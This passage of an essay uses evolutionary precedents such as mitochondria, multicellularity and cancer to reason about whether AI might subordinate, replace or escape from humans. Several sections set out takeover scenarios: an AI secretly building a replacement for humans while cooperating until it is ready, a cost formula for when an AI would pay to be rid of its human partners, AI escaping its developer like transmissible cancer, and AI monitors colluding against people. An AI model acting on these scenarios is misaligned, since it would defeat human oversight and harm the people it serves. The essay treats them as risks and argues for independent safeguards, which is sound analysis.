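That conclusion follows if his premises hold, but the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) states that the paper does not predict such a transition. The precedent also gives mixed evidence about who would end up in control. In *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis*, Tobiasson, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that most of the complex cell's core systems came from the archaeal host, while the bacterium's limited contribution mainly concerned energy and the iron–sulphur clusters.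 The host, which kept control, was the established partner, as humans are in the partnership with AI.

The bacterium that became the mitochondrion supplied energy, but AI supplies planning and coordination, which are the functions the nucleus performs in the cell. If the partner that handles information tends to take control, humans can't count on keeping control just because they were there first.

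### Merging on purpose

People might avoid a subordinate role by deliberately joining their minds to AI. In his 1960 paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis", the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a close partnership between people and computers. He compared this to the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it, neither of which can reproduce without the other. People would set goals, ask questions and judge results, while computers did the routine work that took up most of a researcher's day.

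*Modern Machine and Deep Learning Systems* (2021) explains that Licklider saw no true symbiosis in the machines of his time, which merely extended an operator who supplied all the initiative and direction. It adds that some people now think such symbioses are common, mostly with the computer as host and the person as symbiont. Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever. He thought machines would eventually surpass the brain at most of its functions, though this might take ten years or five hundred.

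Brain–computer interfaces, which connect the brain to a computer through electrodes, are still far from merging human minds with computers. Most work on implants aims to help people who can't move or speak. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Davis reported that a man with motor neurone disease could converse at about 32 words a minute using a system that turned his attempts to speak into text with about 97% accuracy. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had enrolled about 20 people in its trials by early 2026. Its device has 1,024 electrodes, about one for every 84 million neurons in the brain. These are remarkable medical achievements, but they only give people another way to operate a computer.

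Beren Millidge suggests connecting humans directly to AI minds. If AI systems could exchange their internal states, people who only talked and typed would miss most of what they shared. A direct connection might let people take part. But a faster connection helps only if the human has something useful to send, and it is hard to say what that would be once AI is better at everything.

*AI as Part of Self* (2026) argues for "symbiotic cognition", in which a person and an AI think together and constrain each other. It cites studies in which such partnerships did better than either unstructured help from AI or full automation, though the benefit depended on how much the human and the AI complemented each other. In the mid-2000s, a chess player with a program could beat a program playing alone, but programs then became so strong that the person had almost nothing to add.

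Catching mistakes is one thing a human part could do. Suppose an AI makes a serious mistake in a fraction e of its decisions, each mistake costs L, the human catches a fraction k of them, and consulting the human costs c per decision. The human is worth consulting if

e × k × L > c

If an AI errs 1% of the time, each mistake costs $1,000, and a human catches half the mistakes, then consulting the human saves an average of $5 per decision. That is worthwhile if each consultation costs $2. If the AI improves until it errs only 0.1% of the time, the saving falls to 50 cents, and a rival that doesn't consult a human will do better, even though the human still catches half the mistakes.

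Rainey and Hochberg's suggestion that humans would contribute reproduction and energy is weaker still. Mitochondria convert food into a form of energy the cell can use, but AI systems run on electricity, and human bodies only consume energy. People build and repair power stations, but robots could learn to do that. AI systems also don't need human children to make more AI systems.

In a merged mind, the human part might still contribute the purpose. An AI may be better than a person at every task and yet have no reason to choose one goal over another except what its makers gave it. This is the most attractive version of merger, but being useful would not secure the human's role, because a merged mind that pursued human purposes would still have to compete with AI systems that pursue only growth, like Carlsmith's locusts.

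It would also be hard to know whether the human part was still deciding. If 99% of a merged mind's thinking happened in the machine, the machine could shape a person's wishes before the person felt them. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out a related gap in Rainey and Hochberg's framework. Even if a human and an AI system became one evolutionary individual, they would need further organisation to become one mind. Without it, merger could leave a person with their own experiences and wishes inside a larger system that did not respond to them.

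### Depending on each other

Mutual dependence might protect humans even if they could not merge with AI. Hendrycks hopes that coalitions of AI systems would restrain cheats, but worries that they might collude against people. He suggests making the spread of AI depend heavily on humans, for example by letting only people authorise new copies. He regards this as an artificial restriction that evolution might eventually overcome, though it could help while relations between humans and AI settled.

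A dependence protects people only for as long as it would be expensive to escape. Suppose an AI could replace its human partners for a single payment K, and would then save c a year. If it discounts the future at a rate r, replacement pays when

K < c ÷ r

Suppose an AI would save $1 billion a year by getting rid of the humans. It would pay up to $20 billion to do so if it discounts the future at 5%, and up to $100 billion if it discounts at 1%. A more patient AI is therefore harder to keep in this kind of partnership, although patience usually makes partners more reliable.

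Insects and their bacteria also show how a dependent partner can become less valuable. Bacteria that pass only from parent to offspring live in small, isolated populations and can't easily repair harmful mutations. *Extended genomes* calls this an "evolutionary rabbit hole", which is easier to enter than to leave. Aphids need bacteria called *Buchnera*, whose damaged proteins break down in heat, and this may limit where aphids can live. According to *Discovery of a novel symbiotic lineage associated with a hematophagous leech*, when such a partner deteriorates too far, the partnership can break down, the host can acquire a second partner to make up for the losses, or a new microbe can replace the old one.

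Humans could lose skills in the way that symbionts lose genes. If engineers stopped learning to run power stations because AI ran them well, they would lose their ability to cut the power as well as their usefulness. Humans would then depend on AI but not the reverse, even though no AI had set out to become independent.

A new symbiont can replace an old one without being a better partner. *Experimental Sodalis infection eliminates ancient insect symbiont* reports an experiment in which a newly introduced bacterium eliminated the ancient one that beetles already carried. The new bacterium provided no overall benefit and continued to harm the beetles. The loss was possible because the beetles could survive without the old bacterium under some conditions. Humans who were helpful to AI but no longer necessary would be in much the same position as the old bacterium.

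### Where the comparison breaks down

The mitochondrion kept its place in the host cell because it supplied something the cell could not easily get elsewhere. Humans now supply AI with such things, including chip factories, electricity and legal authority. But AI developers are trying to automate much of this work, whereas nobody was trying to design a replacement for the mitochondrion.

Evolution also has no foresight, which protected the mitochondrion. Each step towards replacing it had to benefit the cell at the time, or at least do little harm, so natural selection could not build up a substitute that would be useful only when complete. An AI could plan a complete replacement for humans, put resources into it before it was useful, and keep cooperating until the last part was ready. The two billion years that mitochondria have lasted are therefore weak evidence about how long AI would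 need humans.

Foresight helps humans as well. People can refuse laws that make AI devices compulsory, train enough engineers to run essential services without AI, and require a human vote before an AI-run firm can copy itself. The bacterium could not do the equivalent, which would have been to refuse to enter the cell, keep a spare copy of its genes outside, and demand a say in how the cell divided. Rainey thinks partnerships with inherited assistants might arise without anyone intending them, but if they depended on a law, a legislature would have a clear chance to reject it. The replicating firms he describes would be harder to stop, because owners could create them one profitable copy at a time.

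Such terms would work only if people could still enforce them after AI became the stronger partner. Requiring human approval means little if the AI writes the only report that voters can understand, or if it can persuade them to approve anything. People would need independent ways to check the partnership, and they would need to be able to leave it in practice. They have both to some extent today, since most essential work can still continue without AI.

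## What the evolution of multicellular life suggests

The other evolutionary precedent that writers apply to AI is the move of single cells into multicellular bodies. This was a fraternal transition, which unites relatives, and it shows how completely parts can give up control to a whole. The distant ancestors of a liver cell lived alone and reproduced for themselves. Now all of a liver cell's descendants die with the body, however well the cell works. Mitochondria lost nearly all their independence too, but mothers still pass them on to their children.

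### How cells became bodies

Multicellular life has evolved more than 50 times, according to Pentz, MacGillivray and colleagues (2023) in *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles*. It often begins when cells divide and fail to separate. The clump may have an advantage over single cells, such as being too big for a predator to swallow. Some living green algae suggest what the intermediate steps looked like. *Chlamydomonas* lives as a single cell, *Gonium* in groups of 4 to 16, *Eudorina* in groups of 16 to 64, and *Volvox* in colonies of up to 50,000 cells, according to *Defining and finding lifelike entities with a lazy filter* (2025).

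Natural selection can act on clumps of cells only if the clumps reproduce. Outside conditions can at first scaffold this reproduction, as in Rainey's proposal for humans and AI. *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* gives the example of reeds in a pond. In this example, bacteria need a reed to hold their mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. Each reed carries a separate mat, and when one mat collapses, cells from another can settle the empty reed. Mats that hold together and spread cells to other reeds leave more mats behind, so selection begins to act on mats as well as on cells.

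Cells in larger groups often specialise. In some kinds of *Volvox*, most cells only swim, while a few large ones produce all the young. Biologists call the cells that can found the next generation the germ line, and the rest the soma. A muscle cell belongs to the soma, but the germ line carries the same genes. A gene that makes muscle cells work hard for the body can therefore reach the next generation through eggs and sperm, even though the muscle cells leave no descendants in it.

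Not every group follows this path. *Getting at the basics of multicellularity* (O'Malley, 2022) describes bacteria that can't survive alone and always reproduce as whole groups, as well as slime moulds that live as single cells until they run short of food. O'Malley doubts that one explanation could cover them all.

### Why it helps to start from one cell

Cheats can exploit a group that shares its benefits by taking them without contributing. Suppose there are ten groups of ten cells, and each group contains one cheat that reproduces 20% faster than its neighbours. All the groups do equally well, and the cheats' share of all cells rises from 10% to about 12% in a generation. Suppose instead that each group grows from a single cell, and one of the ten founding cells is a cheat. Nine groups then contain only cooperators, and one contains only cheats, which have nobody to exploit. If that group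 leaves half as many offspring as the others, the cheats' share falls to about 5%.

Starting from one cell thus makes the members of a group close relatives and exposes cheats to the harm they do. Pentz and colleagues tested how much relatedness matters with two kinds of baker's yeast that differed in only two genes. In "snowflake" yeast, new cells stay attached to their mothers, so each cluster is a family. In "floc" yeast, separate cells stick together and form mixed clumps. They grew 20 populations of each kind for 24 weeks. Every day they selected for fast growth, which is mainly a property of cells, and then for fast sinking, which is mainly a property of groups.

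Selection improved the groups in snowflake yeast, whose members are relatives, but mostly improved the individual cells in floc yeast, whose members are not. By the end of the experiment, floc yeast sank 12 times as fast as its ancestor when each grew separately, while snowflake yeast sank only 30% faster. But when the researchers mixed evolved yeast with its ancestor, floc had no clear advantage at sinking, because the ancestral cells joined its clumps and sank with them. Its advantage was in growth, where it gained 24%. Snowflake yeast gained 28% at sinking and about 6% in growth.

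However, single-cell beginnings may have evolved for a reason other than reducing conflict. *Fragmentation modes and the evolution of life cycles* argues that releasing one cell at a time is often the best way to keep the parent group large. Reduced conflict would then be a lucky side effect.

### Policing and cancer

Relatives still have conflicting interests, so many groups also need policing. Honeybee workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker shares half her genes with her own son, a quarter with the queen's son, and about 15% with another worker's son if the queen has mated with ten males. Each worker would do best by laying eggs herself, but she gains more from the queen's sons than from her sisters'. Workers eat one another's eggs, and few lay any. This kind of policing can work even when the police are selfish, as long as each of them loses when others cheat.

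Bodies limit how often their cells divide, make damaged cells destroy themselves, and send immune cells to kill some of those that don't. Cancer begins when these controls fail and selection among cells returns. Cells that divide faster or evade the immune system leave more descendants inside the body, even though they are destroying it. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) describes how damage to the systems that regulate cells can undo their cooperation in this way.

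Several safeguards work much better than one. If a body has N cells, and each cell has a chance u of losing any one of k independent safeguards, the expected number of cells that lose them all is

N × uᵏ

If each safeguard had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in any given cell, a body of 30 trillion cells with a single safeguard would have 300 million runaway cells. Two safeguards would leave 3,000, and three would leave an expected 0.03, or about a 3% chance of having one. These numbers are only illustrative, and cancer is more likely in reality because a cell that has lost one safeguard may multiply before it loses the next. The risk is higher still when every cell shares a flaw. If a person inherits a fault in one of the three safeguards, the expected number of runaway cells rises from 0.03 to 3,000. Similarly, most children who inherit one faulty copy of a gene that normally prevents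 eye tumours develop them.

Cancer usually dies with its victim, but a few cancers have gained the ability to infect other animals. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* gives examples from dogs, Tasmanian devils and marine shellfish. In each case, cells from one animal's body became a separate line of descent, subject to natural selection. The dog cancer spreads mainly through mating and has outlived the dog in which it arose by thousands of years.

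### When cheats became a germ line

A group can also survive its cheats without policing them. *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity* (Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues, 2014) investigated whether cheats could become part of a group's life cycle. The experiments used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that evolves simple groups when it grows in an unshaken tube of broth. Mutants that produce glue form a mat at the surface, where they get more oxygen. Making glue slows a cell's growth, so cheats that stop making it but still get the oxygen multiply until the mat collapses.

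A mat can't travel to a new tube by itself, but a loose cheating cell can, and its descendants may evolve the ability to make glue again. The researchers therefore made cheats the only way for a mat to reproduce. Each mat had six days to stay intact and produce cheats. The cheats then went into a fresh tube and had three days to produce glue-making cells, one of which founded the next mat. In the first attempt, all 120 separate lines died out by the sixth generation, mostly because they produced too few cheats in time.

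The researchers then arranged 120 lines in 15 sets of eight and replaced any line that failed with a copy of a surviving line from its set. After ten generations, the mats were significantly better at producing new mats but contained fewer cells. In one line, a mutation had created a genetic switch by making a stretch of DNA unusually likely to gain or lose a letter, which turned the glue off or on. The mat now produced cheats on schedule, somewhat like a body producing germ-line cells.

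In a parallel experiment, the researchers removed the cheats and founded new mats from glue-making cells. These mats also became better at reproducing, and they produced cheats more slowly than their ancestors. But their individual cells became better at reproducing too, so the mats' success could simply be a result of the cells' success. Only the mats that reproduced through cheats showed signs of becoming a new kind of individual.

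The 2014 paper concluded that the group's fitness had become "decoupled" from that of its cells, rising while theirs fell. *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, 2022), which shares three authors with the 2014 paper, helped to correct this. It points out that the experiment measured the success of mats over a whole life cycle but that of cells only while a mat was growing. When both are measured over the same events, they must be equal in the long run, because the mats consist of the cells.

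A made-up example shows how the illusion arises. One strain has 100 million cells in each mat, but half of its mats die before reproducing. Another has 60 million cells in each mat, but 90% of its mats survive to reproduce. Every surviving mat founds two more. After ten generations, the first strain has as many mats as it started with, while the second has about 357 times as many. Judging by a single mat, the second strain's cells seem to have made a sacrifice, but by then they outnumber the first strain's by more than 200 to one.

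The cells in the experiment therefore grew more slowly in the short term, but their lineage benefited in the long term. That trade-off helps genes spread, but it would appeal much less to a person, who usually wants to live well and not just leave descendants.

### A thousand days of snowflakes

The longest experiment on the origin of bodies uses snowflake yeast. William Ratcliff and Michael Travisano began by growing ordinary yeast in tubes, spinning the tubes once a day and keeping whatever sank fastest, which favored clusters because they sink faster than single cells. Quanta Magazine (2015) reports that within about two weeks, or 100 yeast generations, the population had shifted almost entirely to snowflake-shaped clusters. Losing one gene is enough to produce them. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* explains that each new cluster passes through a single-cell stage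 because of how the branches break. This protects the yeast from internal conflict without it having evolved any policing.

In 2018 a team in Ratcliff's laboratory started a much longer version. *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity* (Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of 600 daily rounds of selection, or about 3,000 generations. In all five populations that could not use oxygen, the average cluster grew from around 100 cells to about 450,000 and became visible to the naked eye. Its volume increased about 20,000-fold. The clusters were weaker than gelatin at first but became as tough as wood, because their cells grew longer and their branches tangled together. A tangled cluster could hold together even after some of its connections broke. Clusters of yeast that used oxygen grew only about six times larger.

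Tong, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment*, followed ten of the populations to 1,000 days. All ten doubled their set of chromosomes within the first 100 days and kept the extra copies, although yeast with doubled chromosomes normally loses the extra copies within a few hundred generations. Doubling makes cells larger and longer, which makes clusters larger. When the researchers selected for small clusters instead for 70 days, 22 of 40 test populations lost some of the extra chromosomes and nine returned roughly to the original number. Bozdag reports on his website that the experiment has passed 1,500 days, or about 7,500 generations.

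Snowflake yeast is still far from being an animal, because its cells have not given up reproduction to a germ line. But they have become less suited to living alone, which they no longer do. Bourrat and colleagues note that a long cell would be at a disadvantage on its own, while in a cluster its shape helps the whole group.

A move to group life can become hard to reverse. *Historical effects during experimental evolution of multicellularity in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* describes an earlier experiment in which multicellular yeast returned to living as single cells when conditions changed. But Conlin's *The entrenchment of multicellularity* reports that both snowflake yeast and digital organisms can become entrenched in group life fairly quickly, as mutations that would restore independence become rarer and more harmful. A society that stopped training people to work without AI could likewise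 find it hard to go back.

The experiments have two limits. First, the researchers decided every day which yeast survived, and *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* stresses that selecting for fast sinking isn't meant to copy any particular pressure in nature. Second, growing as a family does not protect a cluster from outsiders. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* describes another yeast species in which single cells cling to snowflake clusters, sink with them and grow faster than the clusters do.

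### Super-minds and mind cancer

Beren Millidge thinks minds could go through a similar transition. He first asks why ancient Egypt did not conquer the world, given that each conquest brought in resources for the next. A pharaoh could not be everywhere, so he had to rely on generals, who might seize the throne, and officials, who might keep the taxes. Millidge thinks these coordination problems are the real limit on the size of states and organisations.

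Instead of relying on a general, an AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. If this removed most of the difficulty of coordination, AI minds might combine into what Millidge calls super-minds, as cells combined into animals. Their parts could then specialise much more than people, who have to cope with almost anything that happens. A liver cell can specialise this much because it only has to function as part of a liver.

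The speed of light would limit even super-minds. A signal needs about 17 minutes to cross a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit, so a mind of that size could have only a few thoughts an hour that involved all of it. Sending a question to the nearest star system and getting an answer would take almost nine years. An AI that wanted to settle there would have to send a successor and trust it, so it would face its own alignment problem.

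Some parts of the super-mind might start to copy themselves at the expense of the rest. Millidge calls this "mind cancer" and suggests that alignment would become the super-mind's defence against it. He presents this as speculation, but biology offers some support for it. Copies of one AI are even more closely related than the cells of a body, so they would have little reason for conflict at first, though much depends on what they want. Copies that all want more paperclips share a goal, but copies that each want to keep themselves running have a reason to fight over scarce computers. An argument that persuades one copy to defect might also persuade a million of them, just as an inherited fault removes the same safeguard from every cell.

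Minds might also merge only temporarily. Millidge gives the example of the slime mould, whose cells live separately, come together to reproduce, and then disperse. AI systems, perhaps with people among them, could join into a larger mind for some purpose and leave when they are finished.

Joining a temporary super-mind is more attractive for humans than becoming part of a permanent body, because anyone who can leave can refuse bad terms. But Millidge doesn't mention that some members may be sacrificed for the rest. When the slime mould *Dictyostelium* reproduces, about a fifth of its cells form a stalk and die, lifting the others up so that they can spread as spores. Because the cells that gather need not be close relatives, some strains cheat by contributing less than their share to the stalk. People would want to know before joining a temporary super-mind who would be sacrificed. The floc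 yeast also suggests that loose groups of unrelated members may evolve much less as groups. Temporary super-minds might therefore lose to permanent ones, unless flexibility was worth more than integration.

### Cells in a larger mind, or the body around it

The analogy's implications depend heavily on which part humans play. If they are the cells, they can expect the larger mind to support them as long as they are useful to it, and to discard them when they aren't. The human body replaces hundreds of billions of cells a day. The cells do not control what the body does, and most leave no descendants.

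Cells reliably give up their own reproduction to serve the body because they are kin, but humans and an AI would not be. A skin cell's genes are passed on through the body's eggs or sperm, while a person who gave up having children to serve an AI would not be helping any relatives by doing so. People would therefore have more reason to resist than cells do, and the AI would lack the evolutionary reason that bodies have for keeping their parts cooperative. A union of humans and AI would join unrelated parties, as happened when the ancestor of mitochondria began living inside another cell.

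A cell also belongs to one body and can't leave, while a person may belong to a family, a firm, a church, a union and a country, whose memberships overlap. One of Millidge's readers thinks that people benefit a great deal from this overlap, and that forcing society into a strict hierarchy would be difficult and harmful. Someone who loses a job, for example, can turn to a family or a union for help. The overlap is a good reason to doubt that humans will soon become like cells. But its protection would weaken if one AI system came to manage people's work, money and friendships, because a conflict with that system would mean losing all three at once.

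The largest difference is moral. As far as anyone knows, a skin cell has no experiences, so nothing can go well or badly from its point of view. Biologists can reasonably call the origin of animals a success without considering the welfare of the cells. If humans lost their freedom to a more capable whole, its success would not make up for the loss in the same way, because each person has experiences and a life that can go well or badly.

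Humans might instead be the body in the analogy. AI began inside human civilisation, as cancer begins inside an animal, and people want it to go on serving that civilisation instead of multiplying for itself. This version gives more practical guidance. It implies that several independent safeguards are better than one very good one, and that a variety of AI models is better than copies of a single model. It also shows why escape matters so much. An AI that depends on its developer's computers stands to lose them if the developer collapses, but one that can pay for its own computers elsewhere is more like the dog cancer, which no longer needs the dog it came from.

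Immune cells defend the body because they share its genes, but humans have no such kinship with AI systems. AI systems that police other AI systems might have more in common with the systems they watch than with people. They could also turn on the people they were meant to protect, as an immune system can attack the body's own tissue.

Humanity is also less unified than a body. No organ gains by sheltering a tumour, but an AI that one country regards as a cancer might be another's best weapon. Unlike a tumour, an AI system that had experiences might also have moral claims. People would then need a better reason for destroying it than its desire to live independently.

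The bacterial mats suggest a stranger possibility, because cheats that had once destroyed the mat became its way of reproducing. If human civilisation spread to other stars by sending AI systems to build new civilisations there, AI would be its germ line. Humans would be the soma, which each new civilisation might rebuild for as long as it was useful. But the cheats that left the mat shared ancestry with its other cells and gave rise to new mats in turn. Humans would have no such guarantee of being reproduced, so they would have to make sure that the AI systems leaving Earth had a reason to want more humans.

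### The life that stayed single-celled

Most single-celled life never joined a body, and it is still doing well. Bacteria outweigh all the world's animals many times over. O'Malley argues that the usual reasons for treating multicellular life as important apply equally to single-celled life, so it would be a mistake to see microbes as the losers.

Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, an opinion essay from November 2023, draws a hopeful lesson from this. Major innovations in evolution open up new niches, or ways of surviving, but don't close all the old ones. After plants and animals appeared, some microbes carried on much as before, and others moved into new places such as animals' guts. Humans might also keep a niche. Unlike machines, they need oxygen and organic food, so perhaps they could persuade the machines to mine the outer planets and leave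 Earth alone.

The differences between cells and people weaken this version least. Bacteria are only distantly related to animals, and they survived without belonging to the same groups as animals or receiving special care from them. But humans have little of what made bacteria so hard to replace. Some bacteria can double their numbers in half an hour, and bacteria as a whole can live on almost anything, from sunlight to sulphur. Humans take decades to raise a generation and need farmland, clean water and a narrow range of temperatures. In these respects they are much more like gorillas than like bacteria.

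Animals also depend on microbes to recycle the nutrients that all life uses, but machines might not need humans for anything. A species of bacterium can lose 99.9% of its members to an antibiotic and recover within a day. Biologists would say the species survived, but the same loss among humans would kill nearly everyone and leave eight million people.

The essay's own argument about competition makes the niche look less secure. It describes two hypothetical countries run by AI, where humans no longer contribute much to the economy. One devotes itself to its people's pleasure, while the other spends less on them and more on resources and technology. The second grows stronger, may conquer the first, and may eventually get rid of its own people too. The essay concludes that humans should try to stay economically useful. The separate niche it describes therefore depends on the machines having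 no use for Earth, or on an agreement that stops a country like the second from taking it.

Even if the niche lasted, humans would survive without much influence. Microbes have changed the whole planet, for example by adding oxygen to the air, but they never decided to and can't decide to stop. Humans who kept Earth would be better off than microbes, because they could at least govern themselves there.

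The essay also argues that early conditions matter. Many kinds of large animals appeared during the Cambrian explosion, more than 500 million years ago. Many left no descendants, while the survivors founded the major groups of animals alive today, and some biologists think other outcomes were possible. If AI is similar, people have the most power to steer it now. The yeast experiments support this up to a point, because cells could leave their groups more easily before they had adapted to group life. But Cambrian animals did not know they were founding anything, so their history is evidence only that early events can have lasting effects, not that anyone could have predicted which ones would. The essay acknowledges that it will be difficult to turn its advice into specific rules while even computer scientists don't know how AI will develop. It adds that countries would have to apply those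 rules fairly consistently, which they have not done with climate change.
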